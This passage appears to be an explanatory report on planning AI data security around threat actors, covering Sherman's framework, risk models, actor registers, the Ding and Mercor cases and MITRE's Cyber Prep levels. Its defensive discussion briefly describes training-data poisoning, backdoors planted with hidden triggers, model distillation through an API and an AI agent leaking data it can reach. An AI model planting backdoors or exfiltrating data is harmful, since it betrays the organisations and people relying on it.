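# Planning AI data security around threat actors and what they want

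## What threat-actor-based planning is and what it protects

Threat-actor-based planning is a way of deciding how to protect data by asking who might attack it, what they can do and what they want. A threat actor is any person, group, company or state that may deliberately do harm. In an AI system, the method covers the examples the model learns from, the numbers that training produces, and the software people use to access the model.

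Organisations need a method like this because they cannot protect everything equally. For example, a medium-sized research university might have a large collection of health data for training AI models, and more routers and connected devices than its staff can secure. A start-up whose main asset is an image recognition model might have locked down its own accounts but depend on many vendors and contractors, any of whom could give an attacker a way in. Each has to decide what to protect first, and from whom.

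Both are hypothetical cases from *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), in which Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, sets out the method for AI. The right defense depends on both who the attacker is and what they want. Encrypting the health data stops a thief who cannot break the encryption, but it does nothing about a saboteur who slipped false records into the collection before the university downloaded it.

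Little of this is unique to AI. In *Sourcing a threat assessment*, Britain's Government Security Group asks teams that run government digital services to know the motivation, intentions and capabilities of anyone who may try to harm them. Sherman's main contribution is to identify the AI-specific targets and connect them to older security practice.

### The seven data components

Sherman divides the data behind AI into seven components.

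| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples from which a model learns its patterns | Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages |
| Testing data | Examples that show how well a trained model handles new cases | A government agency's private test set for judging a model before buying it |
| Model | The whole program that takes an input and returns an output | Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral AI |
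| Model architecture | The layout by which data flows through the model's layers | ResNet, a 2015 design for image recognition |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training; with the architecture, they are enough to run it | The numbers that link a self-driving car's sensor readings to steering and braking |
| Application programming interface (API) | Software through which other programs send data to a system and get data back | The interface through which a medical student's script submits a batch of clinical images to a commercial model |
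| Software development kit (SDK) | Ready-made code that a developer builds into an app to add a function | Vercel's AI SDK, which helps developers put language models into their software |

Unlike the other items in the list, APIs and SDKs are code that data passes through. Sherman includes them because virtually every major AI company offers access to its models through an API, and because so much AI data travels this way. When someone photographs a bird with an identification app, an SDK in the app may send the picture to a model in the cloud and return the name of the species. A badly secured interface can expose any data that passes through it, even if the company's servers are well protected.

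Damage to one component can also affect another. Because a model's weights depend partly on its training data, someone who alters the data also alters the weights, without touching the machine that stores them. A model consists of an architecture and weights, so if the architecture is already public, as ResNet's is, a thief needs only the weights to have the whole model.

Most public worry is about model weights, but Sherman argues for listing all seven components because attention in Washington shifts from one to the next. Around 2018, the prevailing view was that the country with the most training data would win at AI, and many policy papers argued for weak privacy laws for that reason. Attention then moved to the theft of model weights, which stronger privacy and security rules would have helped prevent. A single organisation can also focus too narrowly on one component, for example by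 protecting its weights heavily while leaving its API open to anyone who guesses a password.

### Basic security terms

Security specialists classify harm to data by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, and stealing a model's weights violates it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without permission, as someone does when they tamper with a training set. Availability means that people who need the data can get it when they need it, which deleting the only copy prevents. All three kinds of harm can happen at more than one stage of a project. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places risks to data in every phase from development and testing to deployment and operation.

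Data also moves between states. It is at rest in storage, in transit between systems, and in use while a computer processes it (Sherman calls the last two "in motion" and "in processing"). A protection that applies in one state may not apply in the next. For example, a company may encrypt its training data on disk but leave it readable during a training run, because ordinary software cannot compute on encrypted data. Some techniques do allow this, including homomorphic encryption, and Sherman cites Apple's work on it.

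Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. Anyone who gets both the encrypted file and the key can read the file, so careful organisations keep the keys on separate, more tightly guarded systems. This practice is called key isolation.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals tampering. But an attacker who swaps the file may be able to swap the published hash too. A digital signature lets people detect this swap, because the publisher signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

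None of these tools can show whether the data was good when it was collected. Suppose an organisation collects training data from the web, and someone has already planted harmful examples on the pages it visits (an attack known as poisoning). The hash of the bad data will still match because, as Sherman points out, integrity controls on the collected data catch only changes made after collection.

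Sherman finds that many risks to AI data are risks to data of any kind, and that security staff already know how to address them. He names at least two exceptions, poisoning and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and an attacker can plant one through the training data or the model's architecture. He argues that defending against poisoning and backdoors requires ways to filter training data and to test how the finished model behaves, and that encryption and access rules are not substitutes.

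### Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

The account of risk on which Sherman builds comes from the US intelligence community. ODNI's *Supply Chain Risk Management* (2019), a short framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. (Sherman cites the edition of April 2021; the sentences he quotes from it match the 2019 text word for word.)

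Threat combines an adversary's intent, meaning what it seeks, and its capability, meaning the skill, money, staff, time and access it can bring. ODNI tells planners to use the latest threat information to find out whether "specific and credible" evidence suggests that an adversary might target the item in question. In later guidance for organisations, ODNI (2022) again defines adversarial threat as "intent and capability".

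A vulnerability is a weakness, which ODNI classes as either inherent in a system or introduced by someone. Inherent vulnerabilities come from design oversights, poor quality control or faulty processes, usually without malice. For an introduced one, ODNI gives the example of a maintenance technician with unsupervised access to a facility who replaces a broken circuit board with a counterfeit that carries malware. An AI system has an inherent vulnerability if its API doesn't check who is calling, and an introduced one if someone has put a backdoor in its model.

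In the 2019 framework, ODNI defines consequence as whatever follows a successful attack and classes it as either fixable or fatal. These categories are crude, but they are a decent way to start sorting AI data. If someone destroys a training set and the owner has an offline copy, the loss is fixable. The theft of model weights is harder to fix, because no one can take back a copy that a competitor already has. The executives of Sherman's start-up, which has no revenue yet, believe such a theft could put them out of business.

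*Supply Chain Risk Management* (2020), a leaflet from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, ODNI's counterintelligence office, calls risk "a function of" threat, vulnerability, and consequence. It says that risk arises when an adversary's capability and intention align with the opportunity to exploit a vulnerability. The center's *Protecting Critical Supply Chains* (2024) expresses risk as the sum of threat, vulnerability, and consequence.

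The sum is misleading if taken literally. It would give a considerable risk for a skilled and hostile actor even when the system has no usable weakness, whereas ODNI holds that adversaries can succeed only where something is vulnerable. It seems better to treat the parts as conditions that must all hold. This is also more useful, because a defender then needs to remove only one condition and can choose the easiest. The university may never secure all its routers, but if the likely thief cannot decrypt large datasets, encryption removes most of the value of a break-in.

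Likelihood also needs to be treated separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) as covering four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. The counterintelligence centre's 2024 guide puts likelihood under "consequence" and treats the damage separately as "impact", measured by the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A planner who uses those terms could easily confuse how probable an attack is with how bad it would be. NIST's division is clearer, and Sherman also separates the two when he lists the factors for ranking protections.

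### Three approaches and their gaps

Sherman offers three ways to choose protections for a data component. Each begins by identifying the component and its source, but they differ in what to ask next.

Planning by state means identifying whether the data is at rest, in transit or in use, and then looking up the controls that fit. NIST's catalogue of security controls, for instance, has an entry on information at rest that lists encryption, offline storage and special hardware for protecting keys. Staff can do this without knowing anything about their attackers, and they may already have the controls in place for other systems. But Sherman says that technical measures of this kind do little to show which actors have an interest in which datasets. An organisation could encrypt all its disks while the group most interested in it poisoned its training data. The approach also applies directly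 to only five of the seven components, since APIs and SDKs are not data.

Planning by supplier means checking where the components come from. Sherman adapts the rule in banking and export control that firms must know their customers, and calls the result "Know Your Supplier". The organisation finds out who owns the supplier, where it is incorporated and whether a foreign government could pressure it, then checks its security through contracts and audits. This catches problems that an internal review would miss, such as a service provider that pushes API code to hundreds of customers without requiring its own employees to use multifactor authentication. Sherman concedes that the work is often difficult, because many AI suppliers are opaque and many free datasets have no clear chain of custody. Supplier checks also do not protect the organisation's own premises, so they will not stop an employee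 from copying the training data to a personal device, or an intruder from getting in through the organisation's own router.

Planning by threat actor means assessing threat, vulnerability and consequence for a particular component. Its advantage is that the assessment can reorder the whole list of priorities. Attackers may want a dataset that its owner thinks dull, or may be much better at poisoning than a research laboratory supposes. When an organisation uses this approach alone, it leaves gaps that are easy to find, though Sherman does not spell them out.

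One gap in planning around threat actors is accidents. A dataset on a public server with no password is a serious problem even if no one can name the person who will download it. Sherman lists unwitting insiders and users among the threats, but they fit awkwardly with a definition of threat that requires intent. The other gap is ignorance. The plan depends on the quality of its list of actors, and their intent is usually a guess. Even in Sherman's own example, the start-up only suspects what the military hacker wants. Baseline controls, which an organisation maintains whoever the attacker may be, have to cover what the list leaves out.

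The approaches work better together. Sherman recommends choosing controls by the state of the data and the threat actor, with supplier checks across both. A plan that starts from threat actors uses them to set priorities, the state of the data to narrow the choice of control, and supplier checks to cover routes through other people's systems.

Sherman's framework deliberately leaves out compute, the hardware and shared infrastructure on which models run, which he reserves for a companion report. But weights in use sit in the memory of a physical machine, so protecting them also means protecting the hardware. The framework leaves out AI agents too, because Sherman thinks their permissions and partial autonomy add too much complexity. As a result, none of its seven components covers an agent that has permission to read a dataset and send messages, and could therefore leak that dataset.

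### Intent, targeting and targeting intent

Intent is what an actor seeks to achieve or avoid, and how strongly. For example, a state agency that badly wants to stay hidden may pass up a conspicuous attack that it could easily carry out. Targeting is how narrowly and persistently an actor pursues a particular organisation or asset.

Strong intent and narrow targeting don't always go together. An extortion gang that scans the internet for weak passwords has strong intent, because it wants money, but it hardly targets anyone. It will probably move on from a university whose passwords are somewhat better than its neighbours'. An espionage firm hired to get one particular health dataset may want money no more than the gang does, but it will come back after the first failure and try a mobile phone, then a router, then a contractor. Being a harder target than the university down the road is a reasonable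 defence against the gang but almost no use against the firm.

Sherman advises tailoring the protections on a component to the threat actor's "targeting intent". He does not define the phrase, but it is most useful if it means what an actor wants to do with a particular component: take it, copy its function, alter it, destroy it or expose the people whose data it contains. The start-up's model weights show why the definition needs to be this specific.

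A competitor that wants to take the weights has to get the file, which encryption and isolated keys make harder. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't stop a competitor that would be content with a model that behaves similarly, because it can send questions through the API and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The start-up needs hashes and signatures to detect a saboteur's changes to the weights, and a copy the saboteur cannot reach in case the weights are destroyed. Someone who is after the people in the training data may try to extract personal details by querying the model, and then what the developers included in the training set may matter more than how well they secured the weights.

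Targeting intent is specific to one actor and one component. The same intelligence service might want to steal a company's model weights and poison a public dataset the company relies on. These two aims call for almost entirely different defences, but a single entry reading "hostile state, high intent" would hide the difference.

### The procedure in order

The planner's work runs through six steps.

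1. Name the actors who might want one of the organisation's data components. Security firms already track many of them, as Sherman notes, so the planner can begin with existing threat information.
2. Rate each actor's capability, intent and targeting, and write down the evidence for each rating.
3. Match capability to systems. The planner asks which of the organisation's systems, and which of its suppliers' systems, this actor could break into on the way to the component.
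4. Fit protections to targeting intent, so that the measures on each component answer to what the actor would do with it.
5. Rank the measures, because the list will exceed the budget. Sherman's factors for ranking include cost, likelihood and consequence, and also how fast the adversary adapts.
6. Test the plan, and revise it when actors, systems or suppliers change.

Steps three and four are easy to confuse, but they inform different decisions. Capability shows which routes the organisation has to close. Targeting intent determines what it should do to the component itself, assuming some route stays open.

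The steps of threat-actor-based planning don't have to be followed strictly in order. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends a NIST process with four steps (frame the risk, assess it, respond to it, monitor it) and likewise describes them as iterative and not necessarily sequential. In threat-actor-based planning, a planner who discovers at step three that a small data-cleaning contractor can read the entire health dataset has to go back to step one and ask who might be interested in the contractor.

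## Finding out who might target a model or dataset

The first step, naming the actors, should produce a register, which is a table with one row for each pairing of an actor with a data component. A row might read "foreign intelligence service, private testing data", because a planner can't work out what to protect from the actor alone. If the same service might also want the model weights, the planner adds a second row, because the service would probably want them for a different reason and the evidence would be different too.

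Each row records the actor, the component, the actor's targeting intent (what it would do with the component) and the evidence, including its source, its date and how firm it is. Capability ratings can wait until the next step.

The planner fills in the register in three passes. First, the planner works through each component and considers who would gain from it. Next, they search threat intelligence (published or shared information about attackers and their methods). Finally, they check the organisation's own logs, staff access and suppliers. Keeping to this order helps because a planner who starts with threat intelligence will probably list the groups that security firms write about most, whether or not those groups have any use for the organisation's data.

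### Starting from the component

A hypothetical company with 300 employees sells insurers a model for assessing claims. It trains the model on old claim files, which contain medical details and bank account numbers. It pays an outside supplier to have experts label the files. It keeps a private set of disputed claims for testing, and its customers use the model through an API.

The planner asks who would gain by taking each of the seven components, copying its function, altering it, destroying it or exposing the people in it. For the weights, the obvious answers are a rival software company and an engineer who wants to found one. An extortion gang would gain from the claim files because it could threaten to publish them. The testing data is a less obvious target, but it shows which kinds of claim the company finds hard to judge. That would make it valuable to a fraud ring, which would not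 appear on any list of famous hacking groups.

Sherman's list of actors is a useful starting point. It includes states, competing companies and universities in countries known for intellectual property theft, cybercriminals, unwitting insiders and unwitting users. It omits activists and insiders who act deliberately, although he mentions elsewhere that insiders may break access rules on purpose. AI agents can also be attackers, as discussed in the section on revising the plan.

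Most rows are guesses at this stage, and the planner should label them that way. The other two passes supply evidence for some and reasons to drop others.

### Searching threat intelligence

Government advisories describe attackers' methods and sometimes name the group responsible. An indictment usually gives more detail about one person's conduct, including dates, accounts and file transfers, but its claims are only allegations until a court has tested them. Security firms publish reports based largely on what they see in their clients' networks, so they know most about attackers who target organisations that can afford their services. Organisations in the same industry exchange warnings in confidence through sharing groups. Members may hear of an attack before the public does, but often can't pass on the details.

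Some good sources are free. In spring 2026 the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which publishes security warnings, ran a series of updates on a criminal group called TeamPCP. The fifth update labelled one company's statement "First Official Victim Disclosure" and separately reported the volume of stolen data as the thieves' claim. A planner can make the same distinction in the register between what victims disclose and what attackers claim.

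The choice of search terms matters more than the choice of source. A company that searches only for its own name and "model theft" will find little. It should also search for the names of its data suppliers, its cloud providers and the software libraries its engineers install, because news of an attack often appears under those names first.

Two cases from 2026 are worth describing at length because both have detailed public records and they are very different from each other.

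### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

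Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also circulated a company document that referred to Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

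In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret convictions. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too light.

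The US State Department has since gone further than the court did, imposing sanctions on October 19 on Zhisuan, a start-up programme called MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given it seed money in return for a stake, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation. MiraclePlus denies that it ever invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

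A planner can treat it as nearly settled that an engineer with legitimate access took trade secrets while he was preparing to compete with his employer's technology. The role of the Chinese state is still in dispute. Chhabria's ruling doesn't resolve it, because he decided only whether a rational jury could find Ding's intent from May 2022 to April 2023 proven beyond reasonable doubt. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, after the uploads, and wrote in his application that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power.

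Sources give different figures for the amount of material involved in the case. Prosecutors told the jury of more than 500 files in Mint's account, while NDTV Profit gives more than 1,000 files from the 2025 indictment. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing earlier Reuters coverage, gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. These may well be counts of different things. A planner should record the source next to any such number in the register and avoid basing a decision on it.

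A register limited to the seven components in Sherman's framework would have no row for Ding's theft, because chip designs and data centre software belong to compute, which the framework leaves out. A planner should add rows for related secrets, such as hardware designs and training code, when people who can reach the data can also reach them.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). It confirmed a security breach in spring 2026.

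According to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite*, the thieves reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects applications to AI services. TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a free security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials. On March 27 the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the main public repository for Python packages. They were available for only forty minutes, but developers download the library 97 million times a month.

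It is much less clear what the thieves took from Mercor. Before Mercor confirmed the breach, an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have the company's data. The gang advertised 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews. Mercor said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators, but a spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the gang's claim, The Record reported. TechCrunch journalists examined a sample, which included material referring to Slack messages, and videos that purported to show Mercor's AI systems talking with its contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Fortune described the loss of customers' datasets as unconfirmed.

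SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that it is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data if TeamPCP carried out the LiteLLM attack. One group may have sold or given its access to the other. For the register, this means a single breach has two possible actors, one skilled at corrupting widely used software and the other at making money from stolen data.

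Meta responded by suspending its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Clubic reports that the AI developers worried less about personal data than about their labelling instructions, criteria for choosing data and training strategies. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described those methods as exposed, which Mercor had not confirmed. Mercor's contractors, by contrast, filed five lawsuits, some of which allege that the company could have leaked Social Security numbers and addresses.

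### Weighing the evidence

A planner has to decide how much weight to give each of these claims. The following order, from strongest to weakest, is a starting point.

1. Court findings. Both sides have tested the evidence, and the judge has published reasons. But courts are slow (Ding's uploads began almost four years before the verdict), and an appeal can change the result.
2. The victim's own disclosure. The victim has the logs, and companies rarely invent a breach. They do have reasons to say as little as possible about what they lost, especially if they expect lawsuits.
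3. Government attribution. Agencies may hold secret intelligence that would never come out at a trial. They also have policies to defend, and outsiders usually can't check their work.
4. A security firm's attribution. The firm has technical skill and often direct access to the attackers' tools, but it sees only part of an attack and may be selling protection against it.
5. Press reports from unnamed sources. These can be right, and early, but the reader can't judge who is speaking or why.

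The order applies to single claims, and one incident usually produces claims at several levels, so a planner who simply writes "Mercor breach, confirmed" loses the differences between them. The fact of the breach and its connection to LiteLLM rest on Mercor's own disclosure. The claim about TeamPCP's motive rests on the opinion of Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future. Clubic quotes him as thinking that the group clearly wants money, though he also sees a political side that is hard to read. The list of stolen files rests mainly on the word of an extortion gang, which ranks below every source in the order because the gang is trying to sell the files. The sample that journalists saw makes the gang's claim more believable but doesn't confirm the quantities.

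Accusations from business rivals deserve similar caution. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, an article on a Russian business news site, that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's head denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The accusation may be fair, but the accusers have their own businesses to promote, so for now it justifies little more than a question to Mercor from its other customers.

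Incident databases are useful for finding leads but are poor evidence. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports over 2,500 affected organisations in an AI-written summary. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's content as its official view. A planner who wants to use the number should look for the investigation behind it.

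A planner should accept weaker evidence than a court does. A judge must acquit if the evidence falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a person's liberty is at stake, but a company that wrongly lists a state among its possible attackers loses a few hours of work or, at worst, some money on unnecessary protection. It therefore makes sense to keep a row for a state-backed buyer of chip designs after Chhabria's ruling and mark its evidence as contested.

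### What each class of actor has gone after

The cases give uneven support to the five usual classes of actor: states, competitors, criminals, insiders and activists.

The insider row is the best documented. Ding took designs because they would save his own company years of development, and his job gave him access to them. A leaked model is harder to assign to a class of actor. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, includes the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model onto public platforms in a short list of past incidents, but does not name anyone responsible. The leaker could have been an employee, an approved user or an intruder. A planner can enter "unknown person with a copy of the weights" as the actor, which is more honest than guessing a class.

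Competitors want the same things as a disloyal engineer, and sometimes one person is both. By 2023 Ding was working at Google while heading a company that planned to build on Google's technology. A competitor may also not need to steal, because it might buy similar data from a shared supplier, which is roughly what Mercor's critics allege, or try to copy a model's function by distillation. Planners should consider these routes as well as break-ins.

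Criminals seem to care less about which component they get. In 2022, according to Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" that imitated a part of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, and stole data from the computers of people who installed it. TeamPCP's attacks were similarly broad. The research group vx-underground estimates that they took data from 500,000 machines, Clubic reports. The thieves probably learned that they had Mercor's training data only after they broke in, and Lapsus$ then looked for a buyer. Resale makes criminals a more serious threat than they appear, because a competitor that would never hire a hacker might still read a rival's labelling instructions if they turned up online.

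States have strong reasons to want AI data. They may hope to build up their own industry, or to learn how a model behaves so that they can attack it. In Sherman's hypothetical example, a government agency tries out a supplier's model, an employee sends the agency's private test set without enough encryption, and a foreign intelligence service intercepts it. States may also want to poison data rather than take it, which a later section covers. US officials presented the Ding case as a theft for China's benefit, but prosecutors have not yet won the court finding they wanted on that point.

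For activists, the planner mostly has to reason from motive. A campaigner who believes a company trained its model on stolen books would want the training data, to publish a list of titles. Someone who thinks an insurer's model treats disabled people unfairly would want the test results. Both want to expose the company, and neither would have much use for the model's weights. A row for activists is worth adding once a campaign names the company or one of its customers. Until then, activists can stay on a list of possibilities. A group can also fit more than one class. TeamPCP, which wants money, also released a program that wiped servers set to the Iranian time zone.

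### Checking the organisation's own records

In the third pass, the organisation reviews what it already knows. Ding's conduct is a good guide to what to look for. He moved files to a personal cloud account for about a year and did not tell Google about his ties to two Chinese companies. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his identity card several times so that he would seem to be at the office.

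Each of these leaves a trace, but often with a different department. The security team has the file transfers, the building managers have the card records, and the personnel department has the declarations of outside work. A planner who wants to know whether the insider row describes a real threat can ask the departments to compare records and check whether anyone's card opened a door in California on a day when the same person logged in from abroad, or whether anyone regularly sends large files to a private account. Neither finding would prove theft, since people do take work home, but either would give the planner some evidence.

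Staff access matters even if nobody has done anything wrong. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that a large number of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took, according to Infobae. The jury rejected the defence, but access that wide should still worry any company that allows it, because the insider row covers everyone who can open the file. The planner should record in the register how many people can open the file and how many need to for their work. The difference between the two numbers is often the most useful result of this pass.

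Suppliers are harder, because many organisations don't know who they are. In the study by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of workshop participants had only a limited or partial view of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, so the percentage is weak evidence about companies in general. Still, it is striking that people interested enough to attend a workshop on the subject gave that answer.

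To fill in the register, the planner needs to know which components each supplier holds, which other customers it serves and which outside software it relies on. The other customers are easy to overlook. Clubic reports that Mercor worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. A thief who wants the training methods of any one of them has a reason to attack Mercor. Each customer is therefore exposed to some of the actors who target the others, and a small company that shares a supplier with a famous one may need rows for actors who would otherwise never have heard of it.

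### Why careless staff belong in the assessment

An employee who is tricked by a phishing email into giving up a password doesn't want to harm anyone, so a planner who strictly applied ODNI's definition of threat would leave out careless staff.

The register should also cover people who mean no harm, because a hostile actor often succeeds only with an innocent person's help. In another of Sherman's hypothetical examples, a doctoral student downloads a large health dataset to a computer that criminals have already infected, and they steal the data and sell it. Only the criminals intend harm, but the university can do very little about them and quite a lot about the student's computer. If the register lists only the criminals, the planner may never deal with the computer.

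Accidents can also do damage before any attacker is involved. A company that leaves a training set exposed may have to tell thousands of people that strangers could have read their records, whether or not anyone did.

The simplest solution is to give careless staff their own rows, write "none" under targeting intent and name the hostile actor most likely to benefit. This keeps the definition of a threat actor intact and separates careless people from disloyal ones, who need to be handled differently. Watching for secret business ties would have been a sensible way to catch Ding, but it won't stop a tired developer from pasting a password into a shared document. If a company treats every mistake as a possible betrayal, its staff will probably stop reporting them.

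### Where registers go wrong

Thieves who target a model or dataset can be employees with little skill at stealing, but many registers would list only famous state groups, because those groups are frightening and security firms write about them at length. A planner who asks only whether the company would interest a foreign army's best hackers may decide that it wouldn't and consider no other threats. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still continued for months at Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies.

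Registers that list only model weights miss just as much. Ding took hardware designs and the software that runs on that hardware. The Mercor worries were mainly about training methods and contractors' personal details. Weights deserve a row, perhaps several, but a company that looked only for people who might steal weights would have had no warning of either case.

A third kind of register lists only outsiders, probably because it's awkward to list colleagues as possible attackers. The planner can avoid most of the awkwardness by listing roles and situations, such as "engineer with access to the weights who is leaving for a rival", instead of names. Contractors and suppliers' employees need to be listed the same way, since they may have as much access as staff and much less loyalty.

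Registers also become outdated. An entry from January 2026 listing Ding as a convicted spy would have been wrong by the end of August, and the pending appeals could change it again. Dating each piece of evidence makes it easy to see which rows need rechecking.

### A register for the claims company

The hypothetical claims company might end up with the five rows below. The last column contains invented findings of the kind the third pass should produce.

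| Actor | Component | Targeting intent | Outside evidence | What the company found in its own records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who is leaving to join or found a rival | Model weights and architecture | Take | Firm that insiders do this: the court upheld Ding's trade-secret convictions, though he is appealing | 41 people can download the weights, and nine need to |
| Extortion gang | Training data held by the labelling supplier | Take, then threaten to expose the claimants | Firm on the route, from Mercor's own disclosure; weak on what was stolen, from Lapsus$'s claims | The supplier can't say which free software libraries it uses |
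| Rival software company | Model, through the API | Copy its function | Reasoning from motive | One customer account sends ten times as many queries as any other |
| Fraud ring | Testing data | Take, to learn which false claims might pass | Reasoning from motive | All sales staff can open the folder |
| Careless employee or contractor | API passwords | None; the gang or the rival would benefit | Sherman's examples of weak passwords and phishing | Engineers twice posted a password in public code last year |

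Two of the five rows have no outside evidence yet. That's acceptable as long as they are clearly marked that way in the register, and the company's own records may be reason enough to act. For example, the folder that all the sales staff can open is a problem even if no fraud ring ever targets it.

The company has left out foreign intelligence services because it found no sign that any state wants its data. It should record that decision in a separate list of rejected pairings, with the reason and the date. If it later wins a contract to process claims from soldiers or diplomats, that reason no longer holds, and whoever runs the register will need to know why the services were left out. Activists are on the same list, with a note to reconsider them if a campaign group accuses the model of refusing claims unfairly.

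## Rating an actor's capability, intent and targeting

An entry in the register such as "extortion gang" could mean two teenagers with borrowed tools or a business with its own programmers. The planner's second step is to work out which it is and rate the actor's capability, intent and targeting. These ratings and the evidence for them make up the actor's threat profile.

Several research organisations have published scales for rating threat actors. The organisations disagree about what to measure, so the same actor can rate as a serious threat on one scale and a minor one on another.

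### Cyber Prep's five levels

Cyber Prep is a method from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart explains how an organisation can use it to decide how strong an adversary to prepare for. The paper describes five levels of adversary and rates capability, intent and targeting separately.

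| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsophisticated | Very limited resources, skill and opportunities | Disrupt or deface systems, with no worry about detection | May not aim at anyone in particular |
| 2. Limited | Limited resources, enough for a successful attack | Obtain critical information or disrupt systems, with no worry about detection | Picks a class of valuable organisations and attacks whichever offers an opening |
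| 3. Moderate | Moderate resources, enough for several successful attacks | Gain a foothold and take or change specific critical information, while trying to stay hidden | Uses public information to pursue particular organisations persistently |
| 4. Significant | Sophisticated, with resources for several coordinated attacks | Undermine critical parts of the organisation's work, now or later, while trying very hard to stay hidden | Uses its own reconnaissance to pursue particular information, functions and employees |
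| 5. Advanced | Very sophisticated, attacks continuously and creates its own opportunities | Severely impede or destroy the organisation's work, and stay hidden only as far as that requires | Also learns from its earlier attacks, and pursues suppliers and partners |

Capability includes opportunity, so a mediocre programmer with the right password can rate higher than a brilliant one without it. The targeting levels differ mainly in how much research the actor does and how far it will go to bypass the organisation's own defences.

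The intent scale is harder to use because it combines what the actor wants, how badly it wants it and what it is trying to avoid. Worry about detection is absent at levels 1 and 2, strongest at level 4 and weaker at level 5.

Levels 4 and 5 also describe actors who want to undermine or destroy an organisation's work. A spy who only wants to copy the model weights undetected fits level 3 best, however determined the spy is, even though the theft could put a start-up out of business. A planner should therefore write the targeting intent in words beside the number, and shouldn't take a 3 to mean the loss would be moderate.

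### Combining the three ratings

In one of the Cyber Prep examples, an extremist group wants to undermine public confidence by disrupting critical infrastructure. It looks online for organisations whose failure would cause damage elsewhere, then picks one with a reputation for poor cyber security so that it can break in with known techniques and save its small stock of new ones. Bodeau and colleagues rate the group 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting.

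An organisation that uses the highest of the three ratings will prepare for a level 5 adversary, and one that uses the lowest will prepare for level 3. Using the highest makes sense if a group this determined will find the skill it lacks, or if the defender may have underrated the group. Using the lowest makes sense if an attack needs all three factors at once and the group will stay as weak as it is now.

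Bodeau and colleagues offer three more rules and apply all five to eleven scenarios. Four of the scenarios show how much the results can differ between rules. The figures under each actor are its ratings for capability, intent and targeting, in that order.

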